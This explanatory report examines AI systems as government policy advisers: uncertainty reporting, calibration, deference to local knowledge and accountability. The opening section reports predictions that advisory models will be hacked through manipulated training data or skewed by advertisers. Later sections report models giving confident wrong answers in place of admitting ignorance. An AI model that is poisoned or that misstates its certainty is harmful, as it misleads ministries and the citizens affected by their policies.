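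Tampering is a more serious danger with AI advisers than with human ones. In Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?*, Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert at Harvard, predicts that any AI system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked". He said Russian attackers were already manipulating training data. Human advisers can be compromised too. Shleifer invested in Russia while advising its government, but corrupting one economist does not corrupt the rest. Someone who altered a popular model could influence many ministries at once, and each would see what looked like a normal answer. Schneier gave no example of a government that changed a policy because of such an attack.

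Companies that sell AI also have their own interests. Carmem Domingues, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warned at the same event that developers might take advertising money from foreign adversaries and that users might not notice its effect on the answers. Schneier blamed overconfident answers on the companies' choices rather than the technology. He expected governments to use publicly built models for sensitive work, as Switzerland has begun to do. Public models would remove the profit motive but could still make up sources.

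Greece's lenders also had interests, including the safety of their own banks, so this difference from the older cases is smaller than it first seems. But Greek ministers knew those interests and could allow for them, whereas a ministry may not know what commercial deals its AI supplier has made.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about loan conditions apply least to AI advisers, since a government can drop an AI adviser without losing money. The lesson about missing institutions applies almost unchanged, because a pension reform needs competent regulators whoever recommends it. Bolivia's experience suggests checking how many new tasks a plan gives to officials who are already struggling with their old ones.

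Hidden assumptions remain a problem, but in a different form. A Greek official in 2010 could not see the multiplier in the IMF's forecasts, but the forecasters knew what it was. An official today can ask an AI model which multiplier it used and get an immediate answer, but the model may have generated that number only when asked, without having used it in its forecast.

AI also cannot make a policy's results arrive sooner. Bolivia's ministers knew within two weeks that prices had stopped rising, and when they made a mistake in December they could correct it in January. A government that follows bad advice on pensions, from a person or a model, may not find out for 20 years.

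## How an AI adviser should express uncertainty

Officials usually have to choose a policy well before they see its results, so they depend on advisers to tell them how uncertain a forecast is. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long criticised policy analysts for failing to do this. He calls their habit "incredible certitude", which means stating a prediction more exactly than the evidence supports.

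### Six kinds of false certainty

Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, described six practices, and several of them fit the older cases:

- **Conventional certitude.** People treat a prediction as true because everyone uses it.
- **Duelling certitudes.** Experts start from different assumptions and contradict each other, and neither side admits doubt. The World Bank and its critics came close to this over Mozambique's cashews.
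- **Conflating science and advocacy.** An analyst picks the assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want.
- **Wishful extrapolation.** An analyst applies a result where it may not hold, as IMF staff did when they used an average multiplier for rich countries in Greece.
- **Illogical certitude.** The conclusion rests on an error of logic, such as inferring that no policy can change a trait because people partly inherit it.
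- **Media overreach.** Journalists report a finding too early or exaggerate it.

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) uses the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American bills will cost, as its main example of conventional certitude. In 2010 the office forecast that President Obama's health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and the press mostly reported the figure as fact. In 2017 it forecast that a bill to repeal part of the reform would save $337 billion. This time it warned that its estimates were uncertain but did not quantify the uncertainty. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that for many tax changes, a forecaster could honestly report half or twice the official figure.

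Manski recommends starting with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then adding stronger assumptions one at a time. Suppose a ministry surveys 100 people who finished a training course, and 60 of them answer. Of those 60, 45 have jobs. If the ministry knows nothing about the other 40, the share of all trainees with jobs could be anything from 45% to 85%. If it assumes that people who ignored the survey are no more likely to have jobs than those who answered, the range narrows to 45–75%. To report a single figure of 75%, it must assume that the two groups are equally likely to have jobs. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) argues that people who reject one another's strong assumptions can often agree on the wider range.

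Such ranges give no probabilities. Manski suggested that the budget office give a low and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that the true figure is below the low one and a 10% chance that it is above the high one.

### Calibration and how to score it

Once an adviser gives probabilities, officials can check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, about 60 of them should happen. One forecast cannot show whether an adviser is well calibrated, so officials need a record of many.

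The most common score for such a record is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In this invented example, four advisers forecast the same ten events, of which six happen:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every event | 0.33 |
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
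| 60% for every event | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0.20 |

The adviser who always says 90% does worse than the one who always says 50%, because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The adviser who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but no help to an official who wants to know which events are likelier. The adviser in the last row is equally well calibrated and also separates the likelier events from the others. A good adviser needs both calibration and this second ability, which statisticians call resolution.

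### An assumption that decides the answer

An invented country has output of 100 and public debt of 120, and neither would change without spending cuts. The government cuts spending by 6. Each unit of lost output costs it 0.4 in revenue. If the fiscal multiplier is *m*, then:

output = 100 − 6*m*

debt = 120 − 6 + 0.4 × 6*m*

| Multiplier | Output | Debt | Debt as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
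| 0.5 | 97.0 | 115.2 | 118.8% |
| 0.625 | 96.25 | 115.5 | 120.0% |
| 1.0 | 94.0 | 116.4 | 123.8% |
| 1.6 | 90.4 | 117.8 | 130.4% |

An adviser who assumes a multiplier of 0.5 would report that the cut lowers the debt ratio to 118.8%. But the cut raises the ratio if the multiplier is above 0.625, so the adviser should report that threshold along with the forecast.

The threshold comes from a short formula:

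threshold = 1 / (revenue lost per unit of output + debt ratio) = 1 / (0.4 + 1.2) = 0.625

The threshold depends on the debt ratio, not on the size of the cut. With debt at 60% of output it would be 1.0, and with debt at 180% it would be about 0.45. The more a government owes, the more likely it is that a cut will raise its debt ratio at first.

Economists call this threshold analysis. *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes it as finding the value an input would need to take to change the decision. It is easier for an official to judge whether the input is past that value than to estimate it exactly. Nobody knew the exact multiplier in Europe in 2010, but Blanchard and Leigh's estimate of well above 1 would be enough to show that a country in the same position was over the threshold. The example covers only the first year, before any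 recovery in output.

### Five norms that officials can check

Manski and others have proposed some of the norms below. The rest are inferences from the older cases.

| Norm | How to check it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Give a range | About 80% of outcomes fall inside the adviser's 80% ranges | Manski |
| Name the assumption that decides the result | The answer gives the value at which the recommendation would change | Threshold analysis |
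| Say what early sign would show the advice was wrong | The answer names a figure, a date and a source that already publishes the figure | Inferred from Greece |
| Keep the doubt in the summary | Someone who reads only the summary can state the range | Inferred from Greece |
| Decline when there is no evidence | The adviser does not describe a law or study that the official has made up | AI developers' rules, and South Africa's invented references |

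A model can generate a range as easily as a single number, so officials need to check its ranges against results. They can do this quickly for short-term forecasts, such as next month's inflation or tax revenue. A good record on these would be encouraging but would not prove that the model's ranges for a pension reform are reliable. Officials can also ask the same question several times. If a model gives a multiplier of 0.5 in one answer and 1.2 in the next, it has no firm basis for either. Officials can conclude less from consistent answers, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

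In the debt example, with a multiplier of 0.625, output would fall by 3.75 over the year and tax revenue by 1.5, or almost 0.4 a quarter. Tax revenue is a good early sign because finance ministries usually see it every month, well before reliable output figures. It is not conclusive, since revenue can fall for other reasons. Agreeing on such a sign beforehand would have made it harder for IMF staff to keep revising the Greek forecast only slightly.

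The uncertainty in an analyst's findings is often lost by the time they reach a minister. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a British plan to set a minimum price for alcohol, which relied on a model built in Sheffield. The people who presented the model's results knew the danger of sounding too certain, but many interviewees thought the policy debate had not conveyed the uncertainty adequately. One academic wanted ministers to acknowledge that the number of lives saved was an estimate from a model, but did not expect them to recite margins of error.

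AI tools may make this worse, because an official can ask for a shorter version again and again, and qualifications are easy to cut. Someone should therefore check the final summary as well as the full answer. For the debt example, a summary that met the norms could be this short:

> The cut could move the debt ratio from 120% to anywhere between 119% and 130% this year. It lowers the ratio only if each unit of cuts reduces output by less than 0.625 units. If tax revenue falls by more than 0.4 in the first quarter, we should review the plan.

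To decide when an adviser should decline to answer, officials need to compare the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. If the two are equal, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 75%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) proposed stating such a threshold in a model's instructions. They argued that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so even a guess with a small chance of being right raises the expected score.

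### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions from fields including business, law and health. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate is therefore not the share of all answers that are wrong.

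The rate varies widely between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more than its predecessor, at 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper version, was 55%.

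The published scores work out at roughly these numbers for every 100 questions, after rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three models but also the most wrong ones. The best choice depends on whether someone will check the answers. An analyst who looks up every claim might prefer the model that gets more right, while a minister's office with an hour to prepare a briefing might be safer with one that declines more often. The questions test factual recall, so the rates do not measure how often these models would invent an estimate of a policy's effects.

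### How well AI systems judge their own chances

Models can also misjudge their own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, a study published in November 2026, had a leading model choose unsolved problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each one. The model's estimates for 87 problems averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by estimating 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking, because about 71% of the time a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. An official could use such estimates to decide which answers to check first, but not as probabilities.

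The results are better for football. Seven model versions in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) showed no consistent bias in the probabilities they gave for wins, draws and losses. Forecasts with the highest stated confidence were right 73% of the time, and those with the lowest 50%. Football forecasters can use long records of similar matches, but a finance minister planning an unusual reform has no such record to use.

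How well a model forecasts world events depends heavily on the information and software it is given. Li, Li and Cong's *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from a betting market, without web access or background information. On questions settled after the models' training, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the average probability would have scored about 0.216, so the models did only a little better. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. The six models' errors were also more alike on these later events than on earlier ones, which is a reason to worry that many ministries asking about something new would get similar errors.

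Specialised systems do much better. By July 2026 the best had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison used human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. It does not apply to a contest reported that December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), in which ten professional forecasters and AI systems competed over the same summer. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. This time they finished ahead of a team of the ten best systems, but by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it.

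Most of these forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, but policymakers usually ask what will happen if the government does something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the challenges that remain for AI. They are also harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. A good record on elections or inflation is therefore only indirect evidence that a system can predict the effects of a policy.

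### What developers' rules ask for

Some of these norms already appear in the rules AI companies have published for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should acknowledge when it does not know something, avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has, and follow the evidence even where an official body disagrees.

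OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A version from February 2025 told models to mention doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences, as it could in advice to a government.

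The guessing rates show that the models are far from following these rules. OpenAI ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one, but when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so half the time, despite Anthropic's rule about acknowledging ignorance.

The 2024 Model Spec told models not to quantify their own certainty unless asked, so a ministry that wants probabilities should request them. Neither company's general rules require a model to name the assumption that would reverse its advice if wrong, or an early sign that the advice is failing, so a department would have to put those requirements in its own instructions.

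### "Give me a number"

Advisers often say that officials won't accept a range. Manski repeats a story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy if the office expressed uncertainty in its cost estimates.

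Manski replies in part that few people are clinically unable to tolerate uncertainty, since at most about 7% ever have the anxiety disorder associated with it. This is not very convincing, because a minister can dislike ranges without having a disorder. He is more convincing when he suggests that the budget office could publish a low and a high estimate and also give Congress a single figure between them, chosen by a fixed rule.

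An official can also decide without knowing the true figure. One method Manski discusses is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available. In the debt example, suppose the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.6. If the government cuts spending and the multiplier is 1.6, the debt ratio ends up 10.4 points higher than it would have been without the cut. If it does not cut and the multiplier is 0.5, the ratio ends up only 1.2 points higher than it would have been with the cut. A government using this method that cared only about this year's debt ratio would therefore leave spending alone. One that cared about later years would need to repeat the calculation for them.

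Officials sometimes want a yes or no, as staff at the European Food Safety Authority found when they had to say whether foods were safe. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* recommends that decision-makers first define how certain they need to be. If a minister requires a 90% chance that a food is safe and the scientists put the chance at 95%, they can answer yes. The IMF never set such a threshold for the "high probability" in its debt rule.

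### Do people ignore advisers who admit doubt?

Advisers who state their doubt lose less trust than many expect, especially when they express it as a number. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises the result: trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the doubt was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. This is evidence against the vague disclaimers that chatbots often add to their answers. A range such as "between 119% and 130%" is more useful than "this estimate may be inaccurate", and probably reduces trust less.

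People like advisers who sound confident, but this doesn't mean they want false certainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) asked participants to make predictions after hearing advice. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" worse than confident ones, but did not rate advisers lower for giving ranges or probabilities. An AI adviser can therefore state a range confidently.

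Neither set of experiments tested ministers, but *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found that policymakers paid too little attention to the confidence intervals around research results and gave good news more weight than bad. If this is typical, a minister who is given a range may act on the middle of it. Naming the threshold makes this less likely, because a minister who reads "the cut backfires if the multiplier is above 0.625" can see what the uncertainty means for the decision.

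A minister who dislikes a cautious answer can get a more confident one from another chatbot within seconds. A department can't stop this entirely, but it can record each approved tool's predictions and share internally how accurate they were, so that officials can see whether the more confident tool has been right more often.

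## When an AI adviser should defer to local knowledge

An adviser can honestly report a range of estimates and still mislead a government if the estimates come from studies of countries unlike the one it governs. Local knowledge is what people in a place know about its institutions, markets and habits that general theory and data leave out. It would have helped in several of the older cases. In Mozambique, for example, villagers could have told the World Bank how few cashew traders they could sell to. But local people can also be wrong or have reasons to mislead, so an AI adviser needs a way to decide when to defer to them.

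### What Hayek and Scott meant by it

Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He complained that economists respected only scientific knowledge of general rules and overlooked knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living from knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Millions of people each hold a few such facts, and the facts change daily, so no planning office could collect them in time. Hayek wanted the people on the spot to decide, using prices to learn what they needed to know about the rest of the economy.

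In his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott emphasized practical skill, which he called *metis*. A captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship to a local pilot near the harbour, because the pilot knows the harbour's currents and sandbanks from years of practice. Scott also described what happens when planners ignore such knowledge. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree and cleared the undergrowth. The first trees grew well, but the next generation grew poorly, partly because the clearing had made the soil less fertile.

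An AI adviser can acquire local facts more easily than local skill. An official can type a fact about half-empty ships into a chat window, but a ship's pilot may be unable to put into words how to read the water, and a model trained mainly on text would struggle to learn that skill.

Hayek and Scott argued from examples they chose, which cannot show how often general knowledge fails in a new place. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing studies of the same policy in different countries.

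### How well results travel

How well a study's result holds elsewhere, known as external validity, is separate from the study's quality. In a randomised trial, researchers assign a programme by lottery, so they can be fairly sure what it did in that place. Ordinary data are less reliable because people who choose a programme may differ from those who don't.

*Context Matters for Size* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2013) examines whether an official would do better with a good study from elsewhere or a weaker local one, using research on class sizes among other subjects. An American experiment found that larger classes lowered test scores by 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores vary). In India, an experiment found that larger classes made little difference, with scores rising by 0.064, while non-experimental Indian data gave a rise of 0.027. An Indian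 official who used the non-experimental data would have been wrong by 0.037, while one who used the American experiment would have been wrong by 0.334, nine times as much.

Local data also did better in the other four sets of studies that Pritchett and Sandefur examined, though they had very few pairs of studies to compare and called the exercise illustrative. In a World Bank blog review of their paper, Berk Özler accepted its warning about external validity but found little else in it worth reporting. *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, their later paper (2015), added research on small loans and migration. The advantage of local data shrank when researchers had repeated an experiment in several places, but it did not necessarily disappear.

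So much research comes from a few rich countries that an AI adviser may apply its findings where they don't hold. Pritchett and Sandefur describe economists who assumed that private schools do nothing for learning anywhere, because the most rigorous studies, all American, had found almost no effect. But one estimate for Kenya was a gain of 0.98 standard deviations. A model trained mostly on American studies could easily give advice based on the same assumption.

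*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) is the largest comparison, using 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) reports that an official who used the average result of similar studies elsewhere to predict whether a programme's effect would be positive or negative would be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error was 2.5 times as large as the average effect.

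Some results carry over to new places much better. In Vivalt's 2019 version of the study, predictions had the right sign at least 90% of the time for the effect of bed nets on malaria and of conditional cash payments on school enrolment. Predictions about small loans and financial education had the right sign only slightly more than half the time.

Small loans have poor results partly because the term covers very different programmes. In six trials, interest rates ranged from 15% in Morocco to 110% in Mexico, according to the Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty* (2015). The estimated effect on household consumption ranged from a fall of $700 a year in Bosnia to a rise of $600 in Mongolia, though some estimates were very uncertain.

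### Kenya's contract teachers

Vivalt also found that programmes had smaller effects when governments ran them than when charities or academics did. A trial in Kenya tested this directly with contract teachers, who work for a fixed term and earn less than civil-service teachers, and whom a school can in principle replace if they teach badly. Trials in several countries had found that hiring contract teachers was a cheap way to raise test scores.

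*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher. Each school in the other two groups received one contract teacher, managed by the charity World Vision in one group and by the government, on the same terms, in the other. World Vision's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had no measurable effect.

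Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues found signs that this dispute led the government's contract teachers to doubt that their jobs depended on how well they taught. The government also visited schools less often and paid salaries later than World Vision did. Pupils whose teachers waited longer for their pay made less progress.

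A model given the results of every earlier trial could have recommended contract teachers with confidence. To predict the failure, it would have needed information about who would employ the teachers, how the union would react and whether the ministry paid on time. Even a Kenyan study would not have been local enough if a charity had run the programme it tested.

### How much weight a local study deserves

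An official who has both a foreign study and a local one can combine them. In this invented example, a large foreign study finds that a tutoring programme raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.02. A small local study finds 0.02, with a standard error of 0.10. (The standard error shows how far chance is likely to have moved an estimate.)

The foreign study is much more precise, but it measures the effect in another country. The right weights therefore depend on how much the true effects in the two places typically differ:

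weight on local study = (*F*² + *d*²) / (*F*² + *d*² + *L*²)

Here *F* and *L* are the standard errors of the foreign and local studies, and *d* is the typical difference between the two places. If *d* is 0.15, the local study's weight is 0.0229 / 0.0329, or about 70%. The best estimate is then 70% of 0.02 plus 30% of 0.20, which is about 0.07.

| Typical difference between places (*d*) | Weight on the local study | Best estimate |
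|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 51% | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 70% | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 90% | 0.04 |

Enlarging the local study enough to halve its standard error would help a lot, because it would raise that study's weight to 90% and make the combined estimate more precise. A bigger foreign study would hardly help, because with *d* at 0.15 the local study would still get 69% of the weight even if the foreign one had no error.

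The formula assumes that the local study is imprecise but not biased. If studies of its kind are typically off by another 0.10 because of poor design, the official should add 0.10² to *L*², which cuts the local weight from 70% to 53%.

Because nobody can observe *d* directly, Vivalt argues for estimating it from how much true effects have varied between earlier studies, which would give a low figure for bed nets and a high one for small loans. An AI adviser should state the figure it used, because the recommendation may depend on it. For example, if tutoring is worth its cost only when it raises scores by at least 0.10, the best estimate reaches 0.10 only if *d* is below 0.11.

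### When to defer, argue or ask

The example suggests a norm for AI advisers: defer on local facts and on values, argue about general causes, and ask questions before recommending anything. This norm is an inference from the evidence on how results travel, not a rule taken from a government or an AI company. Applied to Kenya's contract teachers, it would work like this:

| Kind of question | Example | What the adviser should do |
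|---|---|---|
| Local fact | Does the ministry pay teachers on time? | Ask someone in a position to know, and accept the answer unless other evidence contradicts it |
| Value | Are higher test scores worth less job security for teachers? | Describe who gains and who loses, and leave the choice to the government |
| General cause | Do people work harder if they could lose their jobs? | Present the evidence from many places, even if the minister disagrees |

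Local facts differ so much between places that foreign evidence about them deserves almost no weight. No study can settle questions of value, because values are not estimates. An adviser who has read thousands of studies has most to offer on general causes. For example, an adviser who deferred to Bolivia's ministers about printing money in 1984 would have been useless, however well the ministers knew their country.

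Many questions involve both general causes and local facts. Whether laid-off workers will find other jobs is partly a matter of general economics, but it also depends on whether nearby employers are hiring. IGC, a research centre that works on growth in poor countries, points out that researchers can adjust a foreign result if they know which local conditions matter. The adviser therefore has to find out what those conditions are before it recommends anything. For contract teachers, it could ask who will employ them, who can dismiss them, how often salaries arrive late and what the union has said. A department can test an AI adviser by giving it a request that leaves out an important fact and checking whether it asks for that fact.

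Officials may need little encouragement to trust local sources. Vivalt, Coville and Kc (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked officials and development bank staff to choose between imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment. Policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. They also preferred a programme with local evidence unless one with evidence from another region had an estimated effect 5.8 points larger. These are large differences, because many real programmes raise enrolment by less.

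The preference for local evidence is reasonable, because results from one place often do not hold in another. The preference for a local expert's recommendation is harder to judge, because the choices included no information about what the expert knew. A local expert may be the best guide to whether parents will send girls to a distant school, but has no special authority on whether cash payments raise enrolment in general.

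### Two methods that start from the local problem

In 2005, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed growth diagnostics, a method for fitting economic advice to a country, as an alternative to long lists of reforms. A government looks for the constraint that most limits growth and deals with that first. If private investment is low, for example, economists ask whether borrowing costs too much or projects earn too little. High interest rates and good projects that cannot get loans suggest that finance is the problem. If loans are cheap but few firms want them, returns are probably low, and economists then look for the cause, such as bad roads, scarce skills or high taxes. Hausmann and his co-authors concluded that finance held back Brazil and low returns held back El Salvador, so the two countries needed different reforms.

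Aid agencies have used the method widely, including the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which the American government set up to fund projects in poor countries. But no study appears to compare growth in countries that used it with growth in similar countries that didn't. Economists studying the same country can also disagree about its main constraint.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock developed problem-driven iterative adaptation for governments that struggle to carry out their policies. Officials choose a problem they themselves want to solve, such as rural clinics running out of medicine. They work out its likely causes, try a small change, check the result soon afterwards and adjust. The method was a reaction against reforms that copy how a foreign institution looks without making it work, such as a model procurement law that nobody follows.

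In 2015 Andrews examined 30 successful public-sector reforms. Most of the evidence fitted this method better than the rival explanation, in which a strong leader carries out a ready-made solution. The rival explanation still accounted for some of the successes. The study is weak support for the method because it included only successful reforms, so it cannot show how often the method fails. Andrews had also helped to invent the method he was judging.

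Politics can interrupt this kind of learning, as it did in Kenya. The trial there also compared versions of the teachers' contract. Scores rose most, by 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers were paid more and parents' committees had been trained to oversee them, though only 16 schools tried that combination. Under political pressure, the government hired its 18,000 teachers four months after the trial began, and it did not adopt the features that later proved most successful.

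An AI adviser could help with both methods, for example by comparing interest rates across countries or recording what officials have tried. Officials would still have to choose the problem and find out which changes their staff would accept.

### What local documents and languages can repair

The World Bank, whose own advice had fitted Mozambique badly, now warns governments that importing AI tools unchanged is not enough. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes four common mismatches between the data that developers use to train AI and the places where people use it:

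- Models do worse in languages with little digital text. They scored about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French.
- Dialects confuse them. Replacing one key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.
- Data from one country may not suit another. An Oxford group trained a model on British hospital records to identify likely covid-19 patients, and it did much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam.
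- Models absorb the assumptions of the people who wrote their training data. Several models from rich countries repeatedly linked some groups in India with good qualities and others with bad ones.

The newest models would probably do better on the language tests. The danger for policymakers is that they can't easily see when an AI answer doesn't suit their country, because it can sound as expert as one that does. The World Bank contrasts this with a tractor built for thousand-acre fields, which looks out of place on a one-acre farm.

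A model's weakness in some languages may affect officials less than the people they govern. Nigeria's federal ministries work in English, so their staff can question a model in a language it handles well. But if a ministry uses AI to summarise complaints from farmers who write in Hausa, the AI may misinterpret the people who know most about the problem.

Governments can fill some of these gaps cheaply by linking a model to software that searches local documents for relevant passages before the model answers. Buenos Aires did this for its public chatbot, which helps residents with more than 1,300 official procedures. A finance ministry could add audits, court rulings, budget records and reports on past pilots. In Kenya, payroll records might have revealed the late salaries.

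If the model handles the language badly, extra documents are not enough, and developers have to train it further or build a new one. Chile's national AI centre led more than 60 institutions in adapting one of Meta's models into Latam-GPT, using mostly Spanish and Portuguese text from the region.

None of this supplies facts that nobody has recorded, such as the political motives that models could only guess at in the Romanian test. In clinics in Thailand, a Google tool that screens people with diabetes for eye disease rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images. A visit to a clinic could have revealed this problem, which more Thai text would not have solved.

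AI-written documents could also make the collection worse. The World Bank warns that models trained on the output of earlier models drift towards the most common patterns and become less useful for groups with little data. A ministry that files AI-written briefings among its local documents has a similar problem, because an AI adviser may later present another model's guess as local evidence. Keeping these briefings in a separate collection would reduce the risk.

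### Whose knowledge counts

An AI adviser's user is usually an official, and an official in the capital may know little more about a distant village than a foreigner does. Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers expected better results from development programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their predictions, despite saying they were less familiar with the programmes. Research by ideas42 (2021) in South Africa's Western Cape suggested that municipal policymakers may be too confident that they know what their communities need. An AI adviser that accepts what its user says may therefore be deferring to someone without local knowledge.

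A better approach is to ask who has direct experience of the fact in question and what they would gain from being believed. Kenya's teachers' union was the best source on whether it would fight the use of contract teachers, though it had a reason to exaggerate its strength. It was a poor source on whether contract teachers taught badly, because its members wanted permanent jobs. Mozambique's factory owners knew their own costs but wanted protection from foreign buyers.

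Citizens can correct officials too. In Southeast Sulawesi, Indonesia, a health project collected residents' accounts of the government's insurance scheme and presented the scheme's limitations to officials at a seminar. FHI 360's *How local knowledge can improve the effectiveness of development policies* credits the seminar with encouraging the local government to respond. An AI adviser can read thousands of such accounts, but it will miss the people, often the poorest, who never write to the government.

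When local people disagree about a fact, the adviser should report each version with its source and suggest a way to check, such as visiting ten clinics. Averaging the answers would hide the disagreement. When they disagree about values, the government should decide, because it has the public authority to. But some governments do not represent everyone they rule, and deferring to them can leave out the people who would lose most. The adviser should tell the minister how a plan would affect those people, even if not asked.

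### When local data are false

Official figures are local evidence, but governments sometimes have reasons to falsify them. From 2007 Argentina's government interfered with the national statistics agency, which then reported inflation of about 8% a year. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that inflation was actually about 20%. Shoppers already knew that prices were rising faster than the government admitted, so an adviser that deferred to the official data would have ignored local knowledge.

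If a ministry's official figure is false, linking an AI adviser to the ministry's documents makes the problem worse, because they will all repeat that figure. The adviser should compare important figures with records the ministry does not control, such as shop prices, electricity use or the customs data of trading partners. A mismatch does not prove fraud, since the records may cover different months or define things differently. But the adviser can show how the plan would turn out under each figure. If the plan works only with the official figure, the minister should have someone check that figure before going ahead.

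## Who answers when AI advice fails

An AI adviser can state its uncertainty, ask the right questions about a country and still be wrong. Someone then has to answer for the advice, by explaining it, losing a job over it or paying for the damage. People harmed by foreign advisers have rarely seen any of this happen. Even when Harvard and its advisers settled the case over their Russian project, the money went to the American government.

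### Reviews and complaints at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF created its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 to review the IMF's work. The office is independent of the IMF's managers and chooses its own subjects, and much of what outsiders know about the Greek forecasts comes from its studies. But it is not allowed to interfere with current programmes. Its studies of Greece came out in 2016, six years after the loan. That was too late to help during the 18 months when IMF staff put off a realistic forecast.

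*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), an outside review of the office, urged it to evaluate some work early enough for the IMF to change course. The review also noted that earlier reviewers had repeatedly found too little follow-up on the office's recommendations. The office can embarrass the IMF, but it cannot order a change or compensate anyone.

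Since 1993, the World Bank's Inspection Panel has taken complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. By May 2026 it had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). The Panel checks whether the Bank followed its own policies, for example on consulting or resettling residents. This test does little for victims of bad economic advice, because a wrong forecast is not in itself a breach. A laid-off cashew worker in Mozambique would have had to show that the Bank broke one of its policies.

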